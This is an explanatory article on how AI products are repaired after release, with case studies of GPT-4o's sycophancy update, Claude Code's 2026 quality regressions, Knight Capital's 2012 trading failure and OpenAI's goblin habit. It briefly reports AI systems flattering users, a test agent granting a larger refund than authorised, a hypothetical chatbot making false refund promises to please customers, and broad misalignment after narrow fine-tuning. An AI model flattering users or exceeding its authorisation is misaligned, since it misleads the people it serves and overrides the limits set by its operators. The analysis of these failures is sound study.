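# Misdiagnosed failures and wrong fixes in AI product development

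## How AI products are repaired after release, and what makes a repair wrong

An AI product is software in which a trained model does part of the work, such as a recommender system that picks the next video, a chatbot that answers customers or a program that scores loan applications. Companies keep changing these products after release, both to improve them and because they fail. A deployment failure is harmful or unwanted behaviour in real use, and a fix is any change a company makes in response to one. Some fixes do nothing. Others hide the failure, replace it with a new one or make it worse, often because the team misdiagnosed the problem.

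A symptom is the part of a failure that users or reporters notice or that shows up in metrics. An underlying cause is a condition that keeps producing the failure until someone changes it. A failure may have several underlying causes, which is one reason to distrust claims of a single root cause.

### The repair loop

To repair a released AI product, a team observes a problem, diagnoses its cause, changes the product, tests the change and releases it, then starts observing again. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, describes much the same cycle for products built on language models. People do much of this work by hand. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, who described taking turns on call, sorting through queues of bug reports and comparing groups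 of customers to find where a model was going wrong.

Companies often do too little to observe how their AI products behave after release. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), a survey of practitioners, the answers implied that companies were monitoring fewer than 40% of the models they had in use. They presumably first learned of problems with the rest from complaints.

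Testing usually begins offline, on prepared questions with known good answers. Many companies then run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. If the results look good, the company releases the change to more users in stages. If they worsen later, the team can roll back to an earlier version.

All these tests depend on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what the developer cares about, such as clicks for satisfaction. Proxies can miss a problem, as they did in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline tests generally looked good and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The company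 finished the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Most of the diagnosis came afterwards, so the steps of a repair need not happen in order.

### Where a team can make a change

The table lists the main places where developers can make a change. The times are rough and vary with the size of the model and the company.

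| Place | What the team changes | Usual time | Causes it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | Weeks to months | Wrong, missing or outdated examples |
| Target or reward signal | What training counts as a good output | Weeks to months | Training towards the wrong thing |
| Model training | The length, settings or method of training | Hours to months | Side effects of the training itself |
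| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Hours | Missing or conflicting instructions |
| Output filters | Rules that block or replace outputs | Hours to days | Usually none; they stop known bad outputs |
| Interface | What users see, and the default settings | Days to weeks | Misleading wording, bad defaults |
| Rules and people | Company policy, human checks, staffing | Days to months | Unclear policy, nobody with the power to correct |

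Changing the data, the target or the training settings means training the model again. For a chatbot, OpenAI says it starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then scores the model's responses to prompts, using what it calls reward signals, and trains the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with a new round of this training. Smaller models can be quicker to retrain. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier report on the same engineers' work, reports intervals between retrainings of an hour to a few months. Some teams could not retrain until people had labelled new data.

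A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot or agent receives before the user's own words. Changing it takes minutes, plus any testing the team chooses to do. Engineers like filters because they are nearly as quick to add. One engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues had a model that kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. The engineer added a rule for that name because relabelling the data and retraining was "so much work". Another team, whose support chatbot made up opening hours, blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. Such filters accumulate. One engineer said that removing them is too risky even after the model improves, because nobody knows what else might break.

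Other quick measures limit harm without fixing the cause. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists caps on use, bans on particular users or applications, and complete shutdown.

Whether a repair is direct depends on what caused the failure. If a company's written policy contradicts itself, retraining the model is an indirect fix. τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, provides a small example. In it, an agent serves simulated customers under written rules on matters such as refunds and changes (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks where the policy allowed more than one reading, so an agent could fail by choosing a defensible one. The maintainers of a later version revised all seven by altering the customers' instructions or the expected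 answers, but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that depended on the same clause ended up with opposite correct answers.

Developers can also find the cause too late to remove it from a model. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But a newer model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI relied on a written instruction for that model in its coding tool.

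### Why a trained model is harder to correct than ordinary software

If a conventional program approves refunds for 60 days when the limit should be 30, an engineer can find the line with the number 60, change it, and check that the program now refuses a refund on day 31. A trained model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together and from the text it receives when it is used.

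A fault can also lie in the software around the model. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 open-source agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks in many steps. About 45% of some 57,780 development records concerned the surrounding software, such as the tools, the memory and the checks on results. *SelfHeal* (2026) reports that only 5–7% of agent fixes required a prompt change.

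Researchers have tried to edit a model's weights directly to replace one piece of knowledge without changing the rest. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) tested this on programming models that needed to learn changes in software libraries. Before editing, the models solved every test problem within five attempts. When edits accumulated, they solved almost none under most methods, and their performance on unrelated tasks also fell.

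Model behaviour is also statistical. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model reviewing the same contract against the same policy sometimes reached different decisions on repeated calls, even with the randomness setting at zero. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the test required four correct answers in a row on each of four closely related questions, the average success rate was 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The higher measured rate implies that errors cluster on particular questions. This helps a repair team, which can investigate the clusters, but getting a good answer after rerunning a failed conversation once proves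 very little.

Finally, one change can affect many behaviours. Commey added generic rules to the prompt of a small model that had to answer from supplied documents and cite them, and it went from passing 26 of 30 tests to passing 9. Retraining can affect behaviour even further from the intended change. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping earlier avoided it and kept at least 90% of the intended skill. Retraining doesn't always cause such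 damage, but a team still has to check behaviour it didn't mean to change.

### Four kinds of wrong fix

An invented online shop has a chatbot that handles 1,000 conversations a week about refunds, 600 of them with customers who are entitled to one. The shop has cut its return period from 60 days to 30. The chatbot's wrong answers about refunds have two underlying causes. It draws on both the new help page and an old one that still gives the 60-day limit, and earlier training on customer ratings has made it more likely to give the answer a customer hopes for.

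In a normal week the chatbot promises refunds to 80 customers who are not eligible and wrongly refuses 10 who are. Half of the 80 later complain that no money came, and managers see only those 40 complaints. To find the other figures, someone would have to check every conversation against the order records. The fault is plausible, since *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test agent in an airline setting that gave a customer a larger refund than its instructions authorised.

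Suppose the team tries each of these changes separately, starting from the original chatbot every time.

| Change | Complaints | False promises | Wrong refusals | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Instruction to be accurate about refunds | 38 | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Notice that refunds can take eight weeks | 8 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Instruction never to promise a refund | 2 | 4 | 120 | 124 |
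| More training on customer ratings | 30 | 150 | 5 | 155 |
| Old page removed; order system checks the date | 3 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The instruction to be accurate is an ineffective fix because the failure continues at about the same rate. The chatbot can repeat the old page accurately and still be wrong. The drop from 80 to 76 isn't evidence that the instruction helped, since two weeks of an unchanged chatbot would commonly differ by about 12 by chance.

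A masking fix removes the symptom where the team looks for it but leaves the cause in place. Suppose a chatbot falsely promises refunds, and customers write to ask where their money is. The team misdiagnoses the problem as slow payments and posts a notice telling customers to wait eight weeks. Most of them wait, so complaints fall by four fifths, but the chatbot makes as many false promises as before. Some of the customers who waited will complain two months later, when their refunds still haven't arrived.

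A displacing fix removes one failure and creates another. The instruction never to promise a refund nearly eliminates false promises, but the chatbot now turns away 120 customers with a valid claim. Few of them complain, since they have no reason to doubt the answer. The change is also an overcorrection, because it goes too far and causes the opposite error.

The extra training does the most damage. Customers give high ratings to a chatbot that offers them money, so training on those ratings makes false promises more likely. It also makes the chatbot more soothing when customers come back to ask about their refunds, and only one in five customers who were given a false promise now complains, down from half. False promises rise from 80 to 150, while complaints fall from 40 to 30. A deepening fix like this one leaves the cause stronger, more widespread or harder to detect. This one also masks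 the failure, so the categories can overlap.

Only the last change in the table removes a cause. It deletes the outdated page and stops the model from making the decision about dates. The bias towards pleasing answers remains, but it can do less harm.

### Judging a fix by what the team could have known

These four terms describe what happened after a change. Whether the team chose wrongly also depends on what it knew at the time and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. By that standard, the instruction never to promise a refund was a wrong choice. The shop could have tested it in an afternoon on 50 old conversations with customers entitled to refunds, and would have seen about ten wrong refusals, compared with at most one from the original chatbot. By contrast, if a delivery company changed its date format without warning a month after the shop added the date check, and false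 promises returned, the check would have been a reasonable fix that turned out badly.

It can be hard to judge whether a real repair was wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to make answers shorter. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found nothing that worked before the change and failed after it. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line four days after release. Adding the line was reasonable given the results Anthropic had at the time. It is harder to say whether the company should have run the broader tests first, which it has since committed to doing for every change to that prompt.

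OpenAI had more warning before the GPT-4o update. Its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but the release process had no test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their remarks were vague, mostly concerned tone, and look clearer in hindsight than they were, but they were still a reason to look further before release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

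## The first response: describing the failure and limiting the harm

When reports of a failure arrive, a team has to write down what is failing and limit the harm before it looks for the cause. Without a written description, it may fix the wrong thing, and any harm it hasn't limited will continue while it investigates. But a hurried attempt to limit the harm can do more damage than the original failure.

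### Writing down what fails

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from a handbook for engineers who run large services, says a good problem report gives the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, a way to reproduce the problem. O'Reilly's *Methodological Debugging* adds that the problem should be defined in measurable terms. "It's slow" isn't enough because it leaves out where, when and with which tools someone measured the delay. The team also needs to know whom the failure affects, when it began and how often it happens.

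The description of a failure should not include a cause. When the team at the invented online shop blamed the complaints on slow payments, it was making a diagnosis, and the diagnosis was wrong. It could have described the failure by saying that about 40 customers a week report that the chatbot promised them a refund that hasn't arrived. The obvious next step is to check whether the order system ever approved those refunds, which takes a few minutes and rules out slow payments.

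Asking whom a failure affects can also help a team notice it. Suppose a product gets 1,000 complaints in an ordinary week, 50 of them from people who return to a session after leaving it idle. A bug then doubles that group's complaints. The total rises to 1,050, which is about as much as two ordinary weeks differ by chance, so a team that watches only the total will probably miss the bug. But the group's own count rises from 50 to 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

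The first description will often have gaps, and it is better to write "unknown" in them than to guess. Surfing Complexity's *Dear researchers* (2026) describes services that show signs of overload while their traffic and processor use look normal, for example because an average hides one overloaded machine. It also warns that engineers who reproduce a problem on their own computers haven't shown that it is widespread.

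Automatic monitoring catches a smaller share of incidents in generative AI services than in other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and monitors caught the rest. Strange output could also have several causes, including a wrong setting, a code bug, a customer's misuse or faulty hardware. A failing graphics chip could make a model produce gibberish, for example, so a team that records "the model is hallucinating" may already have ruled out the real cause.

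### Ways to limit the harm

Google's handbook tells engineers facing a major outage to get the system working as well as they can before looking for the cause, even if their instinct is to do the reverse. Meanwhile, they should save logs and other evidence for later. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) defines mitigation as any action that reduces the impact of a breakage, whether or not it addresses the cause.

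Mitigations of this kind are common. In the severe Microsoft incidents that Chen, Yan and colleagues studied in depth, code bugs caused 21.5%, but code changes were the main remedy in only 7.6%. So engineers must have contained at least 64% of the incidents caused by code bugs in some other way. Rollbacks made up 15.2% of all remedies, and improvised measures, such as slowing down one very heavy user, made up 22.4%. Another 19.7% of incidents cleared up without intervention. A team that changes something just before such a recovery can easily conclude that the change caused it.

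For a failing AI product, the main choices are to roll back, switch something off, add a temporary instruction or add a filter.

A rollback restores a version the team has already seen work, and the team can do it without understanding the new fault. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, describes Google's practice of rolling back before investigating. Hilton reports that quick patches on top of a faulty release had often failed at Google or made things worse, because engineers wrote them under pressure. But a rollback helps only if a change caused the failure, and it removes whatever the new version improved. It can also be slow for a large model, as it was with GPT-4o.

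Switching the system off works even when nobody understands the fault, but users lose the service. It is the right choice when harm is serious, fast or impossible to undo. If the shop sent all 1,000 weekly refund conversations to staff, at five minutes each, they would take about 83 hours a week, or the time of about two full-time employees. The shop could probably manage that for a few days. Often a team can switch off only the dangerous part, for instance by removing an agent's permission to issue payments but letting it continue to answer questions.

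A temporary instruction is quick to add and keeps the product running. But the model may not follow it reliably, and the instruction can spoil answers that were fine, as the shop's ban on promising refunds did. Telling the model to say that staff would confirm each refund would probably have done less harm.

A filter is more predictable because it works even when the model doesn't follow instructions, but it catches only outputs that somebody anticipated. Content filters can also malfunction, which was the main symptom in 3.8% of the severe Microsoft incidents. Some filters let harmful text through, and others blocked valid requests.

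The risk a team takes to limit the harm should match the severity of the failure. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) draws this lesson from a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016. Engineers tried a risky procedure to reduce the load on the system, but it didn't end the outage and set off a chain of further failures. If a chatbot writes overlong answers, the team can wait for a properly tested change, but it has to act sooner if the chatbot is sending customers' private data to strangers.

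### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with reasoning effort set to high. This setting controls how long the model thinks, and longer thinking generally gives better results. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting on most tasks. On March 4 the company made medium the default and explained the change in a notice inside the program.

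The complaint was that some users occasionally had long waits, but the fix reduced thinking for everyone who kept the default. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find by adding notices at startup and a visible selector, and it brought back a keyword that requests more thinking. These changes would have been enough if users had simply not known about the setting, but most stayed on medium, and Anthropic restored the high default on April 7. The lower default was a displacing fix because it exchanged slowness for weaker answers, and the notices were an ineffective fix.

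By then another fault had appeared, and a third followed later in April.

| Change | In force, 2026 | Purpose | Unwanted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Less intelligent answers |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper, faster return to a session | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
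| Instruction limiting answer length | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy answers | Lower coding quality |

The middle change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. It also stores recent conversations temporarily in a cache to avoid processing the same text again. After an hour without activity the cached copy would be gone anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point. Instead, the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving the model with less and less record of its reasons. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why other users reported a seemingly unrelated problem, that their usage limits were running out too fast.

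The lower default and the caching bug overlapped for 12 days. The length limit took effect six days after the caching fix, when users had already been complaining for weeks. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its automated tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The caching bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of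 tests. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The length limit was a line in the system prompt that told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's first tests missed the 3% drop it caused. Anthropic found the drop through ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. The drop affected both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7. It was small and appeared on a single test, and Anthropic added the limit too late for it to explain the complaints in March.

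Some users had described the failure in detail. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports that on April 2 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo estimated that the model's reasoning had become much shallower since February. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that Laurenzo found the tool was editing code sooner and with less research.

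Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, in early April. Cherny pointed out that a recent change hid the model's reasoning from saved transcripts, so an analysis of those files might show a drop that hadn't happened. Cherny also mentioned the medium default and a February change that let the model decide how long to think. The objection about measurement was reasonable, and the medium default was a real cause. But a team that finds one plausible cause may stop looking for others, and the reply didn't mention the caching bug, which was also active at the time.

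Anthropic's list of three causes may also be incomplete. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of them. On April 14, when none of the three changes was in force, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints. But some of those complaints must have concerned earlier weeks, and users who hadn't updated the program may still have had the caching bug.

Anthropic's early replies also damaged users' trust. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that users said they felt "gaslit" and that many suspected the company of rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic answered that the problems had specific technical causes, though it acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Shorter thinking does save computing power, so the published evidence doesn't settle how much cost mattered.

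Anthropic could have contained part of the failure much earlier by restoring the high default when the first complaints came in. Some users would have had long waits again while the company looked for a better remedy. But when the caching bug was introduced on March 26, the default would no longer have been a possible explanation, so the bug would have been easier to spot.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

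Knight Capital was an American trading firm whose automated order router handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. The router was conventional software rather than a trained model, but the case shows how a containment measure can spread a fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

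The router split customers' orders into smaller orders for the market. Knight used one of its functions, Power Peg, until 2003 and then left it on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code elsewhere and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would send orders without limit if anything activated it.

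In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched the old code on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work.

On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag activated Power Peg, which began trading without stopping.

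Staff could see a very large position building up, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. They searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to stop the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

This was a deepening fix, because it spread the cause from one server to all eight. The SEC's order doesn't explain the decision. Staff may have assumed that the newest code was to blame, and recent changes are usually a good place to start. But the fault was on the one server that had not received the change. Counting the runaway orders by server would have pointed to it. Hilton recommends the same kind of comparison, showing errors separately for each software version.

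In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC didn't separate the losses before and after the removal, so the cost of the wrong fix alone is unknown. It found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the runaway orders even if nobody knew about Power Peg. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC.

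### When a rollback is safe

Knight's staff did roll back seven servers, so "roll back first" is incomplete advice. A rollback is safe when the old version is known to work, the team can restore all of it, and it is compatible with the current state of the product and its surroundings.

*AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, advises teams to mark a particular version of an agent as known to be good and roll back to it. The version just before the current one isn't necessarily good, since it may have been in use for only an hour.

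A complete rollback covers every server and every part that shaped the old behaviour. For an agent, that includes the model, the system prompt, the tools it may use and the limits on its decisions. These parts depend on each other. Anthropic, for example, adjusts Claude Code for each new model, so restoring an old model while keeping a new prompt could create a combination that nobody has tested.

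Compatibility is the easiest condition to overlook, because the old version hasn't changed. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses data before saving it. The old version can't read any files the new one has saved. Amazon's engineers avoid this by releasing the change in two steps. They first release a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one, and check that every server has it. Usually a few days later, they release the version that writes the new format. If that goes wrong, they can return to the previous version, which reads both formats.

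Knight's old code failed this condition. It had caused no trouble for years because nothing set the old flag. By August 1, customers' orders were arriving with the flag set, which made the same code dangerous. The shop could make a similar mistake without any technical fault. If it rolled its chatbot back to the version from before the policy change, the chatbot would tell every customer that the return period was 60 days.

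The best evidence that a rollback is safe is a successful rehearsal. Mace writes that far too many teams believe they have safe rollbacks and learn otherwise during an outage. Willison (2022) quotes a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database, whose engineers found that a rollback can leave a system in a different state from the one it started in. So before each release, they roll back on purpose and test the result. For agents, AWS recommends rehearsing a rollback every three months and aiming to restore the good version in under five minutes.

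### How temporary measures become permanent

A containment measure that works also removes the pressure to find the cause, because complaints fall and the team moves on to something more urgent. Red Hat's *Navigating AI vulnerability discovery* describes staff who, by the time a proper security patch arrives weeks later, have forgotten which systems were affected and what workaround they used. Red Hat has a commercial interest here, since it sells software meant to prevent this, but engineers also described to Shankar and colleagues filters that had become permanent in much the same way.

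The measure can also hide whether the cause remains. If a filter blocks every false refund promise, the shop can't tell from complaints whether the chatbot still makes such promises. The shop should log the blocked answers and count them every week. It can also run the chatbot without the filter on old conversations, where no customer will see the results.

Some temporary measures, such as OpenAI's instruction against goblins in GPT-5.5, are worth keeping for a while. The team should write down what would make the measure unnecessary, such as the release of the next model. It should also check that the measure has been removed when it is no longer needed. One Reddit user cited by InfoQ reported that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced the revert.

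### A checklist for the first hours

1. If the harm is serious and continuing, switch off the part of the product that causes it.
2. Write down what users expected and what happened, without naming a cause.
3. Record who is affected, since when, how often, and how the team measured it. Mark what is unknown.
4. Save examples of the failure with the model version, system prompt, settings and any documents the model used.
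5. List recent changes, and compare users or servers that received each change with those that didn't.
6. Roll back if the old version is known to be good, complete and compatible with the present state. Otherwise, choose the least risky measure that will contain the harm.
7. Test the measure on cases that failed and on similar cases that worked.
8. Make one change at a time, note when it took effect, and repeat the original measurement. Undo the change if the failure gets worse.
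9. Give every temporary measure an owner, a review date and a condition for removing it.

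## Finding the cause: methods of root-cause analysis compared on one failure

Once a team has limited the harm, it can look for the cause. Root-cause analysis is a structured way to find out why a failure happened and what must change to prevent another. Bowie, Skinner and de Wet (2013), in *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis*, trace the method to manufacturing; hospitals adapted it to investigate harm to patients. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care, divides the work into four steps: collecting data, charting what led to the failure, identifying the root causes and recommending changes. The study assumes that a serious failure results from several causes combined.

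Investigators can take these steps in several ways, and their choice affects which causes they find. OpenAI's goblins are a good test case because the company described its investigation step by step, and the first plausible cause was only part of the explanation.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check those words too. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more than before the release and "gremlin" 52% more. This didn't look especially alarming at the time. For example, a 175% rise could take a word from 4 in every 100,000 answers to 11, and most users would still never see it.

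The creatures became much more common a few months later, with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI compared groups of users. People who had chosen the Nerdy personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78). The personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world, partly explained the habit, but a third of the mentions appeared in responses without that prompt.

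Mentions of goblins or gremlins seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned these creatures with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher.

If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs that mentioned them would score higher in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, and chance would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because OpenAI chose this reward signal from several. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which may have raised their scores. A team could easily check this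 by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in a few hundred outputs and scoring them again.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in use. To see whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, some of the favoured outputs mentioned goblins, and the model learned to mention them more often. When OpenAI reused the model's outputs as example answers in later training, the model became still more likely to mention goblins. The example answers for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

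OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, even though that model never had a Nerdy personality.

### Five whys

In the five whys, a method from Toyota, a team states a problem, asks why it happened, and then asks why about each answer, for about five rounds. *The problem with ‘5 whys’* (Card, 2016) lists the World Health Organization and the English National Health Service among the method's promoters. But NHS England and NHS Improvement's own guide, *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022), says the method gives only "a very superficial review" and advises against relying on it to investigate accidents in complex systems.

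The method needs no statistics and only a few people who know the product. For the goblins, a team might have reasoned as follows:

1. Why does ChatGPT mention so many goblins? Most of them come from the Nerdy personality.
2. Why does that personality mention them? Its system prompt asks for playful language.
3. Why does the prompt ask for that? Some users want a playful chatbot.

The team would probably have stopped there and rewritten the prompt or withdrawn the personality. A team that answered the second question with "because we trained it to" could have traced the problem to the reward signal. But neither team would have had much reason to ask about goblins outside the Nerdy personality, since both had excluded them in their first answer.

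Card shows the same problem in a hospital. A nurse gives medicine to the wrong patient because nobody checked the patient's wristband. The wristband was missing because a label jam, caused by poor design, had broken the printer. Another team could instead ask why two patients with similar names shared a room, and trace the error to a norovirus outbreak and staff who skipped infection control to save time. Card's diagram of the whole accident contains more than 75 causes and contributing factors on 30 paths, so a single root cause is about 1.3% of the total.

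The last answer in the chain isn't necessarily the best thing to change, either. A better printer would help a little. A bar-code reader that releases the medicine only after the nurse scans the right wristband would probably help more, even though it acts near the beginning of the chain.

In the usual version of the favourite teaching example of the five whys, staff at the Washington Monument trace damage from cleaning chemicals to pigeons, from pigeons to spiders, from spiders to midges and from midges to the evening lights. They solve the problem by turning the lights on an hour later. Card reports that the monument was really the Lincoln Memorial, that water did the damage, and that pigeons had nothing to do with it. Delaying the lights did reduce the midges by about 85%, but tourists who had come to take photographs complained every day, and the staff went back to the old schedule.

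### Cause-and-effect diagrams and fault trees

A cause-and-effect diagram, or fishbone diagram, makes a team consider several kinds of cause. The failure is the head of the fish, and each bone is a category. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* describes the procedure, in which the team first chooses the categories and then, for each one, asks why the failure happened. For an AI product, the categories could be training data, reward signals, system prompts, surrounding software, users, and testing.

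A fishbone diagram of the goblin problem would have included both the Nerdy prompt and the reward signal. It would have included the reused outputs only if somebody in the room knew that OpenAI used them in training, so the team should include people who work on different parts of the product. The diagram doesn't show which causes are real or how much each one matters. *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review of the method for veterinary medicine, warns that a factor's position on the diagram is unrelated to its importance. A team would still have had to test each possible cause.

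A fault tree shows how causes combine. The team writes the failure at the top and works down, asking at each level what would be enough to produce the event above. An OR gate means any one of the conditions below it is enough, while an AND gate means all of them are needed. At the invented online shop, the old help page leads to a false promise only if the chatbot uses that page, the customer bought the goods between 31 and 60 days ago, and nothing checks the date. Removing any one of these conditions stops the old page from leading to a false promise.

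For the goblins, the top of the tree would be a goblin in an answer that doesn't need one. Under it, an OR gate would join two branches, answers given with the Nerdy prompt and answers given without it. The first branch accounts for 66.7% of mentions, so withdrawing the Nerdy personality could remove at most about two thirds of them. A team with this tree would have known that this wasn't enough.

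The team would have had more trouble with the second branch. Fault trees suit parts that either work or fail, but the model's habit grew gradually. They also run in one direction, but here the outputs of one round of training became inputs to another. The team could draw a separate tree for each model, but only if it already suspected a loop.

### Comparing changes over time

The team can also plot the failure by date, list everything that changed, and compare users who received a change with users who didn't. This requires dated records and a measurement from before the failure, and it works best when changes come one at a time. OpenAI's first comparison pointed to the release of GPT-5.1, but a new model differs from the old one in so many ways that this barely narrowed the search. OpenAI also says the habit may have started earlier.

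Splitting the data by personality was much more informative. Mentions fell in March, when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. A team that relied on dates could have been misled into concluding that the personality was the cause and the problem was over, because the effect of the reused outputs appeared only with the next model.

The part of a failure that the suspected cause doesn't explain is often the best clue. If the Nerdy prompt had been the whole explanation, responses without it should have mentioned goblins no more often than older models' responses did. With this check, which takes one extra query, the team would have discovered the problem before seeing it in GPT-5.5.

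### Removing a part and running the product again

Any of these methods can produce a wrong explanation. A team can test an explanation by ablation, which means removing the suspected part, as Anthropic did with lines of Claude Code's prompt. It can also use counterfactual re-running, where it takes a recorded failure, changes one thing, and lets the product continue from there. Because a model's answers vary, the team has to run each version several times.

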